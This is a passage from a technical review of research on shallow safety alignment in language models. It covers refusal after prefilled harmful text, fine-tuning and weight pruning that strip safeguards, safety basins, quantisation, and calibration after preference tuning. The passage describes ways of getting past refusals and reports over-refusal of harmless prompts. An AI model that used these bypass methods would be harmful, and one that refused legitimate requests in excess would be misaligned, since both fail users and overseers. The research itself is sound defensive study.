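Refusal often fails once a reply has begun in some other way, so the obvious remedy is to train models on replies that begin harmfully and then refuse. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training draws, the reply was an ordinary refusal. In the other half, it started with between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, often mid-sentence. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

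This training raised the KL divergence at later tokens. When a reply already contained 5 to 40 tokens of harmful text, the original model went on to give a harmful reply 42% to 57% of the time, while the retrained model did so 3% to 5% of the time. The retrained model was slightly less helpful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, compared with 51.8% for the original.

Another test, closer to the flips that users might see, varied the settings that control how randomly the model samples its words, without altering the start of the reply. After the retraining, the rate of harmful replies fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. The formula for *p* and *r* predicts this, since a model that can return to refusing after a harmful start depends less on which first word it happens to sample.

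Lyu and colleagues' experiments include a check on whether extra training on any kind of refusal would produce the same gains. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on either plain refusals or refusals that follow 50 tokens of harmful text. When the reply already contained 25 tokens of harmful text, the model trained on plain refusals continued harmfully 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the other model. With 100 tokens, the figures were 84% and 21%. The gains therefore came from the examples of turning back, but their effect weakened when the harmful text was longer than any in the training data.

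Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, followed this decline further. After 500 tokens of harmful text, models with this kind of training refused only about 40% of the time on average. Young's theory may explain why. If the training objective includes a penalty μ for failing to start a refusal after harmful text, then beyond the harm horizon the optimal model's log-odds of refusing equal the base model's plus μ. A penalty of 5 would raise a 1% chance of refusing to 60%, but a one-in-a-million chance to only about 0.015%. The base model probably becomes less likely to refuse the longer a harmful answer runs, so with the same penalty the trained model would become less likely to refuse too.

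Zhang and colleagues' method gives the model more chances to refuse during a reply, without changing its weights. In a chat model's input, a marker opens each assistant turn, and in safety training, refusals come straight after that marker. The method inserts the marker again partway through a reply, typically every 100 tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If the branch contains a refusal, the system stops the reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the reply.

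They also trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal state at the inserted marker. It distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families, while the state at the last word of the reply was a much poorer guide. The following results are for Gemma 2 9B with 500 tokens of harmful text already in the reply:

| Method | Refused to continue |
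|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.4% |
| Trained on examples of turning back | 58.1% |
| Marker inserted, model writes a branch | 90.8% |
| Marker inserted, classifier decides | 100% |

Shallow alignment, at least in these models, is therefore a failure to use information they already have. A model can contain a clear signal that its reply is harmful and still continue, because nothing in ordinary generation makes it act on that signal. Inserting the marker at regular intervals gives the model a new first word each time, so one unlucky opening no longer determines the rest of the reply.

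A model that turns back more readily might also do so on harmless requests. Training on examples of turning back barely changed Gemma 2's refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, which was 12.8% compared with 14.0% before. Llama 2 wrongly refused more often after such training. The classifier flagged only 0.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, but this figure seems to cover only the refusals it would add to the model's own.

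### Training in stages

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tried to deepen alignment by changing the order of the training data. They took versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi 1.5, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose safety behaviour had been removed, and trained them with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. A pair counted as easy if the model's own reply to the prompt was already closer to the safe reply than to the unsafe one. Training ran through three stages of increasing difficulty, with easier pairs first within each stage. The model at the end of each stage became the reference model for the next.

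To measure depth, they calculated how much the training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies:

$$\delta(t)=\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t}).$$

Averaged over positions 20 to 100 and over the three models, suppression was 3.3 after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after staged training. Suppression is a logarithm, so a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely after ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less likely after staged training. Unlike KL divergence, suppression shows the direction of the change, since it is positive only when the unsafe token becomes less likely.

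The first of those figures is as interesting as the second, because ordinary DPO already affected replies well past the opening. DPO lowers the probability of an entire rejected reply, so unsafe replies in its data provide training on harmful beginnings, which a model in RLHF stops writing. Standard preference tuning therefore doesn't have to be shallow, and its depth may depend a good deal on which replies the data contain.

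The rise from 3.3 to 9.0 may not come from the order of the data. Updating the reference model between rounds has a similar effect to lowering β, and three full rounds would roughly triple the suppression on their own, though the comparison is inexact because each stage used a different third of the data. Kumar and colleagues also trained models in three stages with random order inside each stage. Those models gave more harmful replies than the fully ordered ones, so order seems to help with safety, but the published comparison of depth covers only ordinary DPO and the full method.

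Training a model not to produce one unsafe text doesn't necessarily make it refuse, because a harmful answer can take many forms, and making one of them 8,000 times less likely per token still leaves the others. When a reply had already begun unsafely, the models still finished it harmfully 23% of the time after staged training, compared with 45% after ordinary DPO. On ordinary harmful requests from three benchmarks, the average rate of harmful replies fell from 23.5% to 9.9%, and false refusals on XSTest stayed close to zero.

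### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out a train of thought before they answer, so their first words need not commit them to anything. Developers can train such a model to assess the request while it reasons, as in deliberative alignment, where the model refers to written rules. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for four things: assessing safety in its reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, giving an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and being useful. Per-token KL divergence from the original model stayed high throughout replies to harmful requests. It stayed low on general tasks, which shows that the training didn't change everything the model writes.

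The deeper change came with many more false refusals. These are the averages for a 7B model on two sets of harmful prompts and three sets of harmless ones:

| Training | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 5% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 99% | 48% |
| The same, with harmless examples added | 96% | 22% |

Harmless examples repaired part of the damage, as in Xue and colleagues' experiments with refusal training. A model can therefore differ from its base model throughout a reply and still make mistakes in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

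Reasoning doesn't guarantee depth either. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tracks the divergence of several safety-trained reasoning models during reasoning. Divergence was either low throughout or declined steadily in models trained by two earlier methods, STAR-1 and SafeChain, while the paper's own method kept it higher. But a 7B model trained with STAR-1 handled 94% of harmful prompts safely in Sun and colleagues' tests, close to the 96% for their own model. A model can evidently have low divergence late in its reasoning and still do well on safety tests of this sort.

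*ShallowDefend* (2026) treats some concentration of alignment as unavoidable and trains the model to concentrate it around an explicit decision. The model first writes an assessment, then a token that records its decision, and then a reply that follows the decision. The divergence between the models with and without this training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Because the assessment comes first, the model has more text on which to base its decision than it has at the first word of an ordinary reply. Changing the decision token could still reverse the reply, so the design makes replies more consistent only if the assessment reliably leads to the same decision.

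### Whether current models are still shallow

Qi and colleagues studied models from 2023 and early 2024, but later models have shown a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that models including OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in 2025, normally refused nearly all harmful requests but refused under 10% once a reply contained 25 tokens of harmful text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, kept refusing further into a harmful reply, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls deep alignment an open challenge.

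*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a more cautious survey, concludes that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings, and doesn't establish that later training affects only style. Results from DPO and reasoning-based training support this caution. Shallow alignment looks like a common result of particular data and objectives, which some developers may have avoided by now. Outsiders can't easily check this for the leading closed models, because measuring per-token KL divergence requires the full probabilities of both the finished model and its base model, and companies rarely release either.

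### What KL divergence can tell us about nearby inputs

Per-token KL divergence compares two models on one input, while local consistency compares one model's behaviour on two inputs, so neither determines the other. Safety training could make a model open every reply to a harmful request with a refusal and change nothing else. That change is as shallow as possible, yet the model refuses every paraphrase of a harmful request. Another model could differ from its base model at every token position and still refuse one paraphrase of a request but answer another.

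KL divergence also reflects changes unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues found that most of the tokens the base model still favoured over the chat model were punctuation, formatting and common words. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and reports a divergence of 23.4 on harmless prompts and 18.9 on adversarial ones. Without a comparison with general tasks, such as the one Sun and colleagues made, a high value may mean only that the model has learned to write like an assistant.

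Young also warns that training that acts only on the opening will shift later probabilities by accident, because a network uses the same weights at every position. Young proves that these shifts have no correlation with harm beyond the harm horizon, so high divergence late in a reply is not evidence of deep alignment. Young recommends measuring the probability that the model starts to refuse at several points in a harmful reply. *AlphaAlign* (2025) similarly adds up the probability of safety-related words along the reply, although a model can mention safety without refusing.

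Young's analysis holds the prompt fixed, but Young acknowledges that a model may be deeply aligned on prompts like those in its training and only shallowly aligned on new ones. If so, rewording a request could change *r* as well as *p*, and an average over many requests would hide the change. Measuring both quantities for each of several paraphrases, before and after safety training, would show whether deeper alignment makes refusals more consistent. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, harmful replies under varied sampling fell, which suggests that deeper alignment does make refusals more consistent when the wording stays the same. However, none of these experiments shows how often paraphrases of one request received different verdicts.

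## How safety holds up under later fine-tuning and small changes to the weights

Most of the experiments so far sent different prompts to a fixed model. But after safety training, people also fine-tune models for new tasks, or round the weights to fewer digits (quantisation) so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. Researchers also add random noise to the weights or delete some of them (pruning) to learn how a network stores its safety training.

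Later fine-tuning can remove many of a model's refusals and still leave it treating nearby prompts alike. As an invented example, suppose a model's log-odds of refusing are 2 for every wording of one harmful request and 6 for every wording of another, so it refuses them 88% and 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning then lowers all its log-odds by 3, and the refusal rates fall to 27% and 95%. The model is less safe, but rewording a request still doesn't change how likely it is to refuse. However, two replies to the first request now disagree on whether to refuse 39% of the time, up from 21%, because the log-odds for that request have moved closer to zero, where refusing and complying are equally likely.

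If small changes to the weights weaken a model's safety training, that is evidence about how many weights its refusals depend on and how far typical requests lie from the boundary between refusal and compliance. It doesn't establish whether the model treats paraphrases alike. Damage to a network tends to harm everything it does, so the result shows that safety is especially fragile only if ordinary abilities hold up better under the same change.

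### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models with one pass through ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | GPT-3.5 Turbo: after | Llama-2-7B-Chat: before | Llama-2-7B-Chat: after |
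|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | – | – | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset cut the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can do so more thoroughly by choosing training data for that purpose.

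The fine-tuned models kept their ordinary abilities and did slightly better on some tasks, but the comparison is uneven because Alpaca trains a model on ordinary tasks and not on refusing. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with it. If the cause is forgetting, other skills missing from the data should fade too, so testing one that doesn't conflict with helpfulness would help separate the explanations. Shallow alignment may also contribute, since a small change to the first few tokens can undo a refusal.

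### The weights that refusals depend on

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies a small set of weights in Llama 2's chat models, less than 3% of the total, that matter for refusing but little for ordinary tasks. Without them, the 7B model refused almost nothing, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

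A fall in accuracy from 58% to 50% would remove about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the tests offer two options and the others usually offer four. With another of their methods, accuracy stayed at 58% while the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 0 to 71%.

But Wei and colleagues chose these parts of the network because ordinary ability didn't depend on them. When they dropped that condition and removed the weights most important for refusing, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing 10% of the weights at random lowered accuracy to below 50% and noticeably weakened safety. So safety and ability declined together unless the researchers chose weights that mattered for safety but not for ability. Researchers could also run the reverse test, looking for weights that matter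 for another skill, such as answering history questions, but not for refusing. If there are just as few of those, safety isn't unusual in depending on a small share of the weights.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the weights that matter most for refusing are frozen. Wei and colleagues froze these weights, nearly half the network, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmless examples. The model then failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests, the same share as when nothing was frozen.

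### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured what happens when the weights move in random directions. They scaled each random direction *d* to be as large as the weights θ, layer by layer, and tested models with weights θ + α*d*. An α of 0.1 therefore means a random change one tenth the size of the weights. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the safety basin for two such directions as

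$$\mathcal{B}=\left\{(\alpha,\beta): S(\theta+\alpha d_1+\beta d_2)\le S_{\text{threshold}},\ |\alpha|\le\varepsilon_1,\ |\beta|\le\varepsilon_2\right\},$$

where *S* is usually the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, and ε₁ and ε₂ limit the size of the change.

Peng and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 80 harmful requests, changing each model's weights by varying amounts (α). Each model stayed about as safe as the original for some distance around α = 0, then stopped refusing almost in a single step. Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on three exam subjects changed more gradually, and in US foreign policy it was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than with the original weights. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape, a flat safe region with steep sides, is unique to safety.

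The shape may partly depend on the choice of test. If all 80 requests were plainly harmful and about equally far from the refusal boundary, they would cross it at about the same point and produce a step. Exam questions vary in difficulty, so a weakening model starts failing them a few at a time. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for basic language ability, maths and coding too. Performance was nearly constant inside each basin and collapsed outside it.

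Sample replies from Peng and colleagues' experiment suggest that either safety or ability can fail first. At α = −0.25, Llama 2 still solved a simple sum but complied with a harmful request. At α = 0.25, it refused the harmful request but called the sum unclear. These replies cover only one prompt of each kind and one random direction, so they don't show which order is more common. At both −0.5 and 0.5, the model wrote nonsense, which the measure counted as unsafe because it contained no refusal phrase.

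A model's safety can survive random changes to its weights and still be damaged by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning doesn't change the weights at random. Chen and colleagues found that models withstand sizeable random changes, but that performance falls sharply when the weights move in the worst directions. Both groups also found that larger models withstand more random change.

### Noise and quantisation

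In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) left the weights unchanged and added random noise to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They tested 100 harmful requests, adding noise to one layer at a time. The table shows how often the noise led to harmful replies.

| Model | At the worst single layer | At one or more layers |
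|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 55% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 45% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 41% | 96% |

Without noise, the tuned models almost never gave harmful replies. Gu and colleagues gave the noise the same mean and spread as the activations, so it was as large as the signal, although they describe the shifts as small. In the last column, each request also has about 30 chances to fail. With 28 layers, an independent 8% chance of failure at each would produce a figure of 90%.

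Even with so much noise, the tuned models gave fewer harmful replies at their worst layer than the base models did, so some of the effect of tuning survived. Gu and colleagues tested maths and common-sense reasoning before and after a repair that involved training on altered internal states, but not while the noise was present, so their results can't show whether safety failed sooner than ordinary ability.

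Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Aligned but Fragile*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks was 67.8% at the start. They measured the rate of harmful replies with three methods: a classifier released with the HarmBench test, the Llama Guard 3 classifier, and a search for refusal phrases. The initial rates were between 8% and 13%. All changes below are in percentage points.

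| Change to the model | Fall in accuracy | Rise in harmful replies: HarmBench | Rise: Llama Guard | Rise: no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 2.5 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 11.7 | 15.0 | 28.7 | 28.0 |
| Mild weight noise | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Strong weight noise | 7.8 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Strongest activation noise | 16.0 | 12.7 | 54.3 | 42.7 |

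The best evidence that safety is more fragile than accuracy comes from rounding the weights to 4 bits, which roughly doubled harmful replies but barely lowered accuracy. Operators also do this in practice. Mild weight noise affected safety and accuracy about equally. With strong weight noise, whether safety suffered more depends on the judge.

The judges disagreed most about outputs under the strongest activation noise. A badly damaged model may write neither refusals nor anything useful, and judges can reasonably differ about whether such output is harmful. A drop of one percentage point in accuracy also isn't equivalent to the same drop in refusals, because a model can still get some answers right by guessing.

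### Training for a flatter region

If safety sits in a narrow region of weight space, developers could try to widen it. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, modified preference tuning to minimise the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon).$$

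Near a minimum, changing the weights by up to ρ can raise the loss by at most about ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest curvature. A smaller λ means a flatter region. Yang and colleagues perturbed only neurons linked to safety, because perturbing fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the rise in worst-case loss.

In Llama-3-8B, λ was 25.2 for the base model, 15.0 after DPO and 6.2 after their method. DPO, which is ordinary preference tuning, had already flattened the region. But some flattening is automatic with a logistic loss, because its curvature is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the preferred reply winning. If *p* rose from 50% to 82% and nothing else changed, λ would fall by about as much as it did under DPO.

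Adding flatness alone to DPO had a small effect. On four sets of requests unlike the training data, it cut harmful replies from 28.8% to 26.3% according to one judge, and from 16.9% to 14.1% according to another. On requests like the training data, one judge found a small rise and the other a small fall. The full method cut harmful replies to about 1% on the unfamiliar requests, but it also used a different preference objective and, in one version, an external reward model. These are all safety results, so they don't show whether ordinary abilities would hold up better or worse than safety if the weights changed.

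Liu and colleagues tried to widen the region with zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a direction for training by comparing the loss at two randomly shifted sets of weights:

$$g=\frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

Here *f* is the loss, *v* is a random direction and β now sets the size of the shift. On average, following *g* reduces the mean loss over the neighbourhood rather than at a single point. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama 3 another 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a short zeroth-order stage. HarmBench's classifier found these rates of harmful replies:

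| Condition | Original | After ordinary safety training | After the zeroth-order stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Strong weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

Ordinary safety training cut the rise caused by 4-bit rounding from 15 points to 8, and the zeroth-order stage then cut it to about 5. The zeroth-order stage worked better than the same number of extra ordinary steps, and it hardly changed accuracy on ordinary tasks, with or without rounding. Moving requests further from the refusal boundary may protect refusals more than flattening the region does, but it could also increase false refusals, which these figures don't measure.

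### Safety after training for reasoning

Training a model to reason at length changes its weights far more than a short fine-tuning run does. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. Its Instruct and Think branches start from the same base model, and the Think branch is trained to write out its reasoning. The table shows the share of harmful requests in two benchmarks that led to an unsafe final answer.

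| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Both branches ended up much safer than the base model, but later training stages undid some of the gain, and DPO raised the unsafe rate in both. The branches were trained on different data with different objectives, so the gap between them isn't necessarily due to reasoning. When OLMo's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction-following to 55.7% after training on general tasks.

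Some of the risk may come from reasoning itself rather than from changed weights. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, and Latif and colleagues found 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points more unsafe answers with reasoning switched on. The increase was statistically significant in the three smaller models but not in the largest, which had 8 billion parameters.

They then tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B. The original Qwen model gave unsafe responses 10.5% of the time, and VibeThinker 15.4%. Their method made 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each step, scored the copies' replies, and moved the weights towards the better copies. It also pulled the weights back towards their starting values. After training on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, VibeThinker's unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, and its accuracy on 200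 maths problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe rate was 13.8%.

So safety could recover with almost no loss of maths ability, which suggests that VibeThinker's reasoning training hadn't erased what the model needs to recognise harmful requests. But this was one training run, the same AI judge scored the training and the test, and earlier trial runs had used the same test prompts. Comparing safety with ability also has the same problem as with Alpaca. Reasoning training includes maths practice, so good maths scores don't show that safety is more fragile than other skills the training neglected.

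### What a flat region implies for nearby prompts

Weight changes and prompt changes can have the same effect inside a network. Suppose a layer multiplies a token's vector *x* by a weight matrix *W*. If an edit shifts the vector by δ, a change Δ to the weights can produce the same result for that token:

$$(W+\Delta)x=W(x+\delta)\quad\text{when}\quad\Delta=\frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}.$$

The size of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is ‖*W*δ‖/‖*x*‖. So a model that kept its answer under every weight change up to size ε would also keep it under any shift of that token with ‖*W*δ‖ at most ε‖*x*‖. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude from a theoretical analysis that a larger basin guarantees more robustness to changes in the input.

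Experiments on the safety basin test random changes to the weights, so they support a much weaker conclusion than a test of the worst change would. If a layer's input *x* has *n* entries, a random change Δ of size ε to the layer's weights moves its output by about ε‖*x*‖/√*n*. For Llama-2-7B, *n* is 4,096, and the worst change of the same size moves the output 64 times as far. A model could therefore pass many random tests and still change its answer after a small change in a particular direction.

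A paraphrase replaces whole tokens and often changes their number and order, so it isn't a small shift. The model's consistency across two wordings depends on whether it has learned that they mean the same thing. The basin also doesn't measure false refusals, since a model that refused everything would have a perfectly flat one.

Peng and colleagues' results show how much a prompt can change a model's safety when the weights stay the same. They scored models by their average safety over random weight changes up to half the size of the weights, with 100 as the best possible score. Removing the system prompt lowered one Mistral 7B model's score from 74 to 21, but Llama 2's only from 85 to 81. They also tested Llama 2 with six prompts that other researchers had designed to defeat its safeguards. Four succeeded against the original weights, which are at the centre of the model's basin for plain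 requests. Some slightly altered copies of the model were much safer on the same prompts.

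## Calibration before and after preference training

Few users try ten wordings of a question before trusting an answer. They wouldn't need to if the model's confidence were low whenever it was likely to be wrong or to answer differently next time. Base models are often well calibrated, but models tend to be overconfident after preference tuning.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

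$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\right|.$$

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 60% confidence to 50 answers, of which 30 are right, and 90% confidence to the other 50, of which 45 are right. Confidence matches accuracy in both bins, so the ECE is 0. After tuning, the model assigns 95% confidence to all 100 answers, and 75 are still right, so the ECE rises to 0.20.

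| | Answers right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning: 60% or 90% sure | 75 | 0 | 0.70 |
| After tuning: 95% sure of everything | 75 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After tuning, with every confidence lowered to 75% | 75 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. In the bottom row, the ECE is back to zero, but the user still can't tell which answers to check. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) makes the same criticism of ECE and reports other measures alongside it.

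### Early results on RLHF

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which measured confidence as the probability the model gave to each of the answer letters A to D. On part of the MMLU exam, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after training that included RLHF. The two versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice parts of other exams, so a loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

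A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had reported that a model trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless was very miscalibrated. A simple fix was to divide the logarithms of the model's probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 and rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to one. The same temperature largely corrected calibration on several different tests.

The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests when this should work. Suppose the reward for an answer rises in line with the log-probability that the reference model already gives it, so that *r* = *k* log π<sub>ref</sub>. The optimum is then

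$$\pi^*\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+k/\beta},$$

and a temperature of 1 + *k*/β restores the reference model's probabilities exactly. With two possible answers and an exponent of 2.5, a 60% answer becomes a 73% answer and a 90% answer becomes 99.6%. The model is overconfident, but its confidence still puts the answers in the same order. If the reward instead favours answers for reasons unrelated to what the reference model found probable, no single temperature can undo the change. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* itself warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage of this kind.

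### Confidence in a meaning

Letter probabilities work as a measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions, but most questions to a chatbot have no list of options. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of any one of these strings is a poor measure of the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence in the meaning of an answer instead. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those that meant the same thing, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. The largest group is the model's answer, and its share of the 50 samples is the model's confidence. If 35 samples mean "Paris", the model is 70% confident in Paris. A model is semantically calibrated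 if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Base models are trained only to predict the next token, and it isn't obvious why that should calibrate them over whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with a theorem about cross-entropy, the loss used in this training. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text.

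Take all the questions on which a model has confidence *c*, and let *a* be the share it gets right. Now adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every string in the largest group by *e*<sup>τ</sup>, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The average loss on these questions changes by

$$\Delta(\tau)=\log\left(1-c+c\,e^{\tau}\right)-a\tau.$$

The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second comes from the questions where the correct text belongs to the largest group. At τ = 0 the slope of this function is *c* − *a*, and the function curves upwards everywhere, so some adjustment of this kind reduces the loss exactly when *c* and *a* differ. For example, if the confidence *c* is 70% and the accuracy *a* is 60%, setting τ to −0.44 lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question.

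By the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated over any given grouping of answers if and only if no adjustment based only on its confidence would reduce its loss.

To apply this to real models, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training a model to predict text makes every easy improvement. An improvement is easy only if the model can tell, before it writes the first token, how its answers would divide into groups, though it needn't know which answer is correct. They have proved only related, weaker claims for this part of the argument, so it remains a conjecture.

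To test this, they trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, straight after reading a maths question, which answers the model would eventually give and how often. They used three styles of answer: a single word or phrase, a sentence, and a chain of thought, where the model reasons step by step before answering. Where the add-on learned the task well, the underlying model was well calibrated. The failures were mostly with chains of thought.

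### Why the argument doesn't cover reward

Suppose a model can give one of two answers, A or B, and A has a 70% chance of being right. If the model gives A with probability *p*, its expected cross-entropy loss is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*). This is lowest at *p* = 0.7, so cross-entropy favours a model whose probabilities match each answer's chance of being right. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 1, so the reward favours a model that always gives the more likely answer.

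The KL penalty in RLHF stops the model from assigning an answer a probability of 1, but the probability it does assign depends on the size of β and not on how often the answer is right. DPO's loss is also a form of cross-entropy, but it fits the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another, so at best it calibrates the model's predictions of raters' preferences.

Nakkiran and colleagues say only that their theory gives no reason to expect a model to be calibrated after training on reward. None of this proves that such training must harm calibration.

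### More than 650 tests

They compared base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 evaluations. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, and included five worked examples in the desired answer style in each prompt. These examples remove much of the ambiguity about the task that made base models look unstable in Chatterjee and colleagues' comparison.

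Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Model size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

One comparison covered Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The two fine-tuned versions differ only in the DPO stage, so that stage must be responsible for the gap between them. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't separate training to refuse from training on other preferences.

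Chain of thought also worsened calibration on maths, even in base models, but there it made them underconfident. On grade-school problems, a base model that reasoned first reached many different answers across its 50 attempts, and the most common one was almost always right. If 30 of the 50 attempts agree, the model's confidence is 60%, which is about 40 points too low for an answer that is almost always right. Miscalibration is expected under the theory because a model usually can't predict its final answer before it starts reasoning. Tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on the easier maths set and overconfident on the harder one. So miscalibration in a reasoning model isn't necessarily due to preference tuning.

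The theory also requires the test questions to resemble the model's training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because a model that imitates people may confidently repeat their mistakes.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning is harmless

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect. The theory might suggest that instruction tuning would do no harm, since supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy.

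Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, also found that much of the loss of calibration came early. They tested OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, after each stage of training. Its ECE was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. When they gave the final model's answers to the base model and used the base model's probabilities as the confidence, the ECE was only 0.027.

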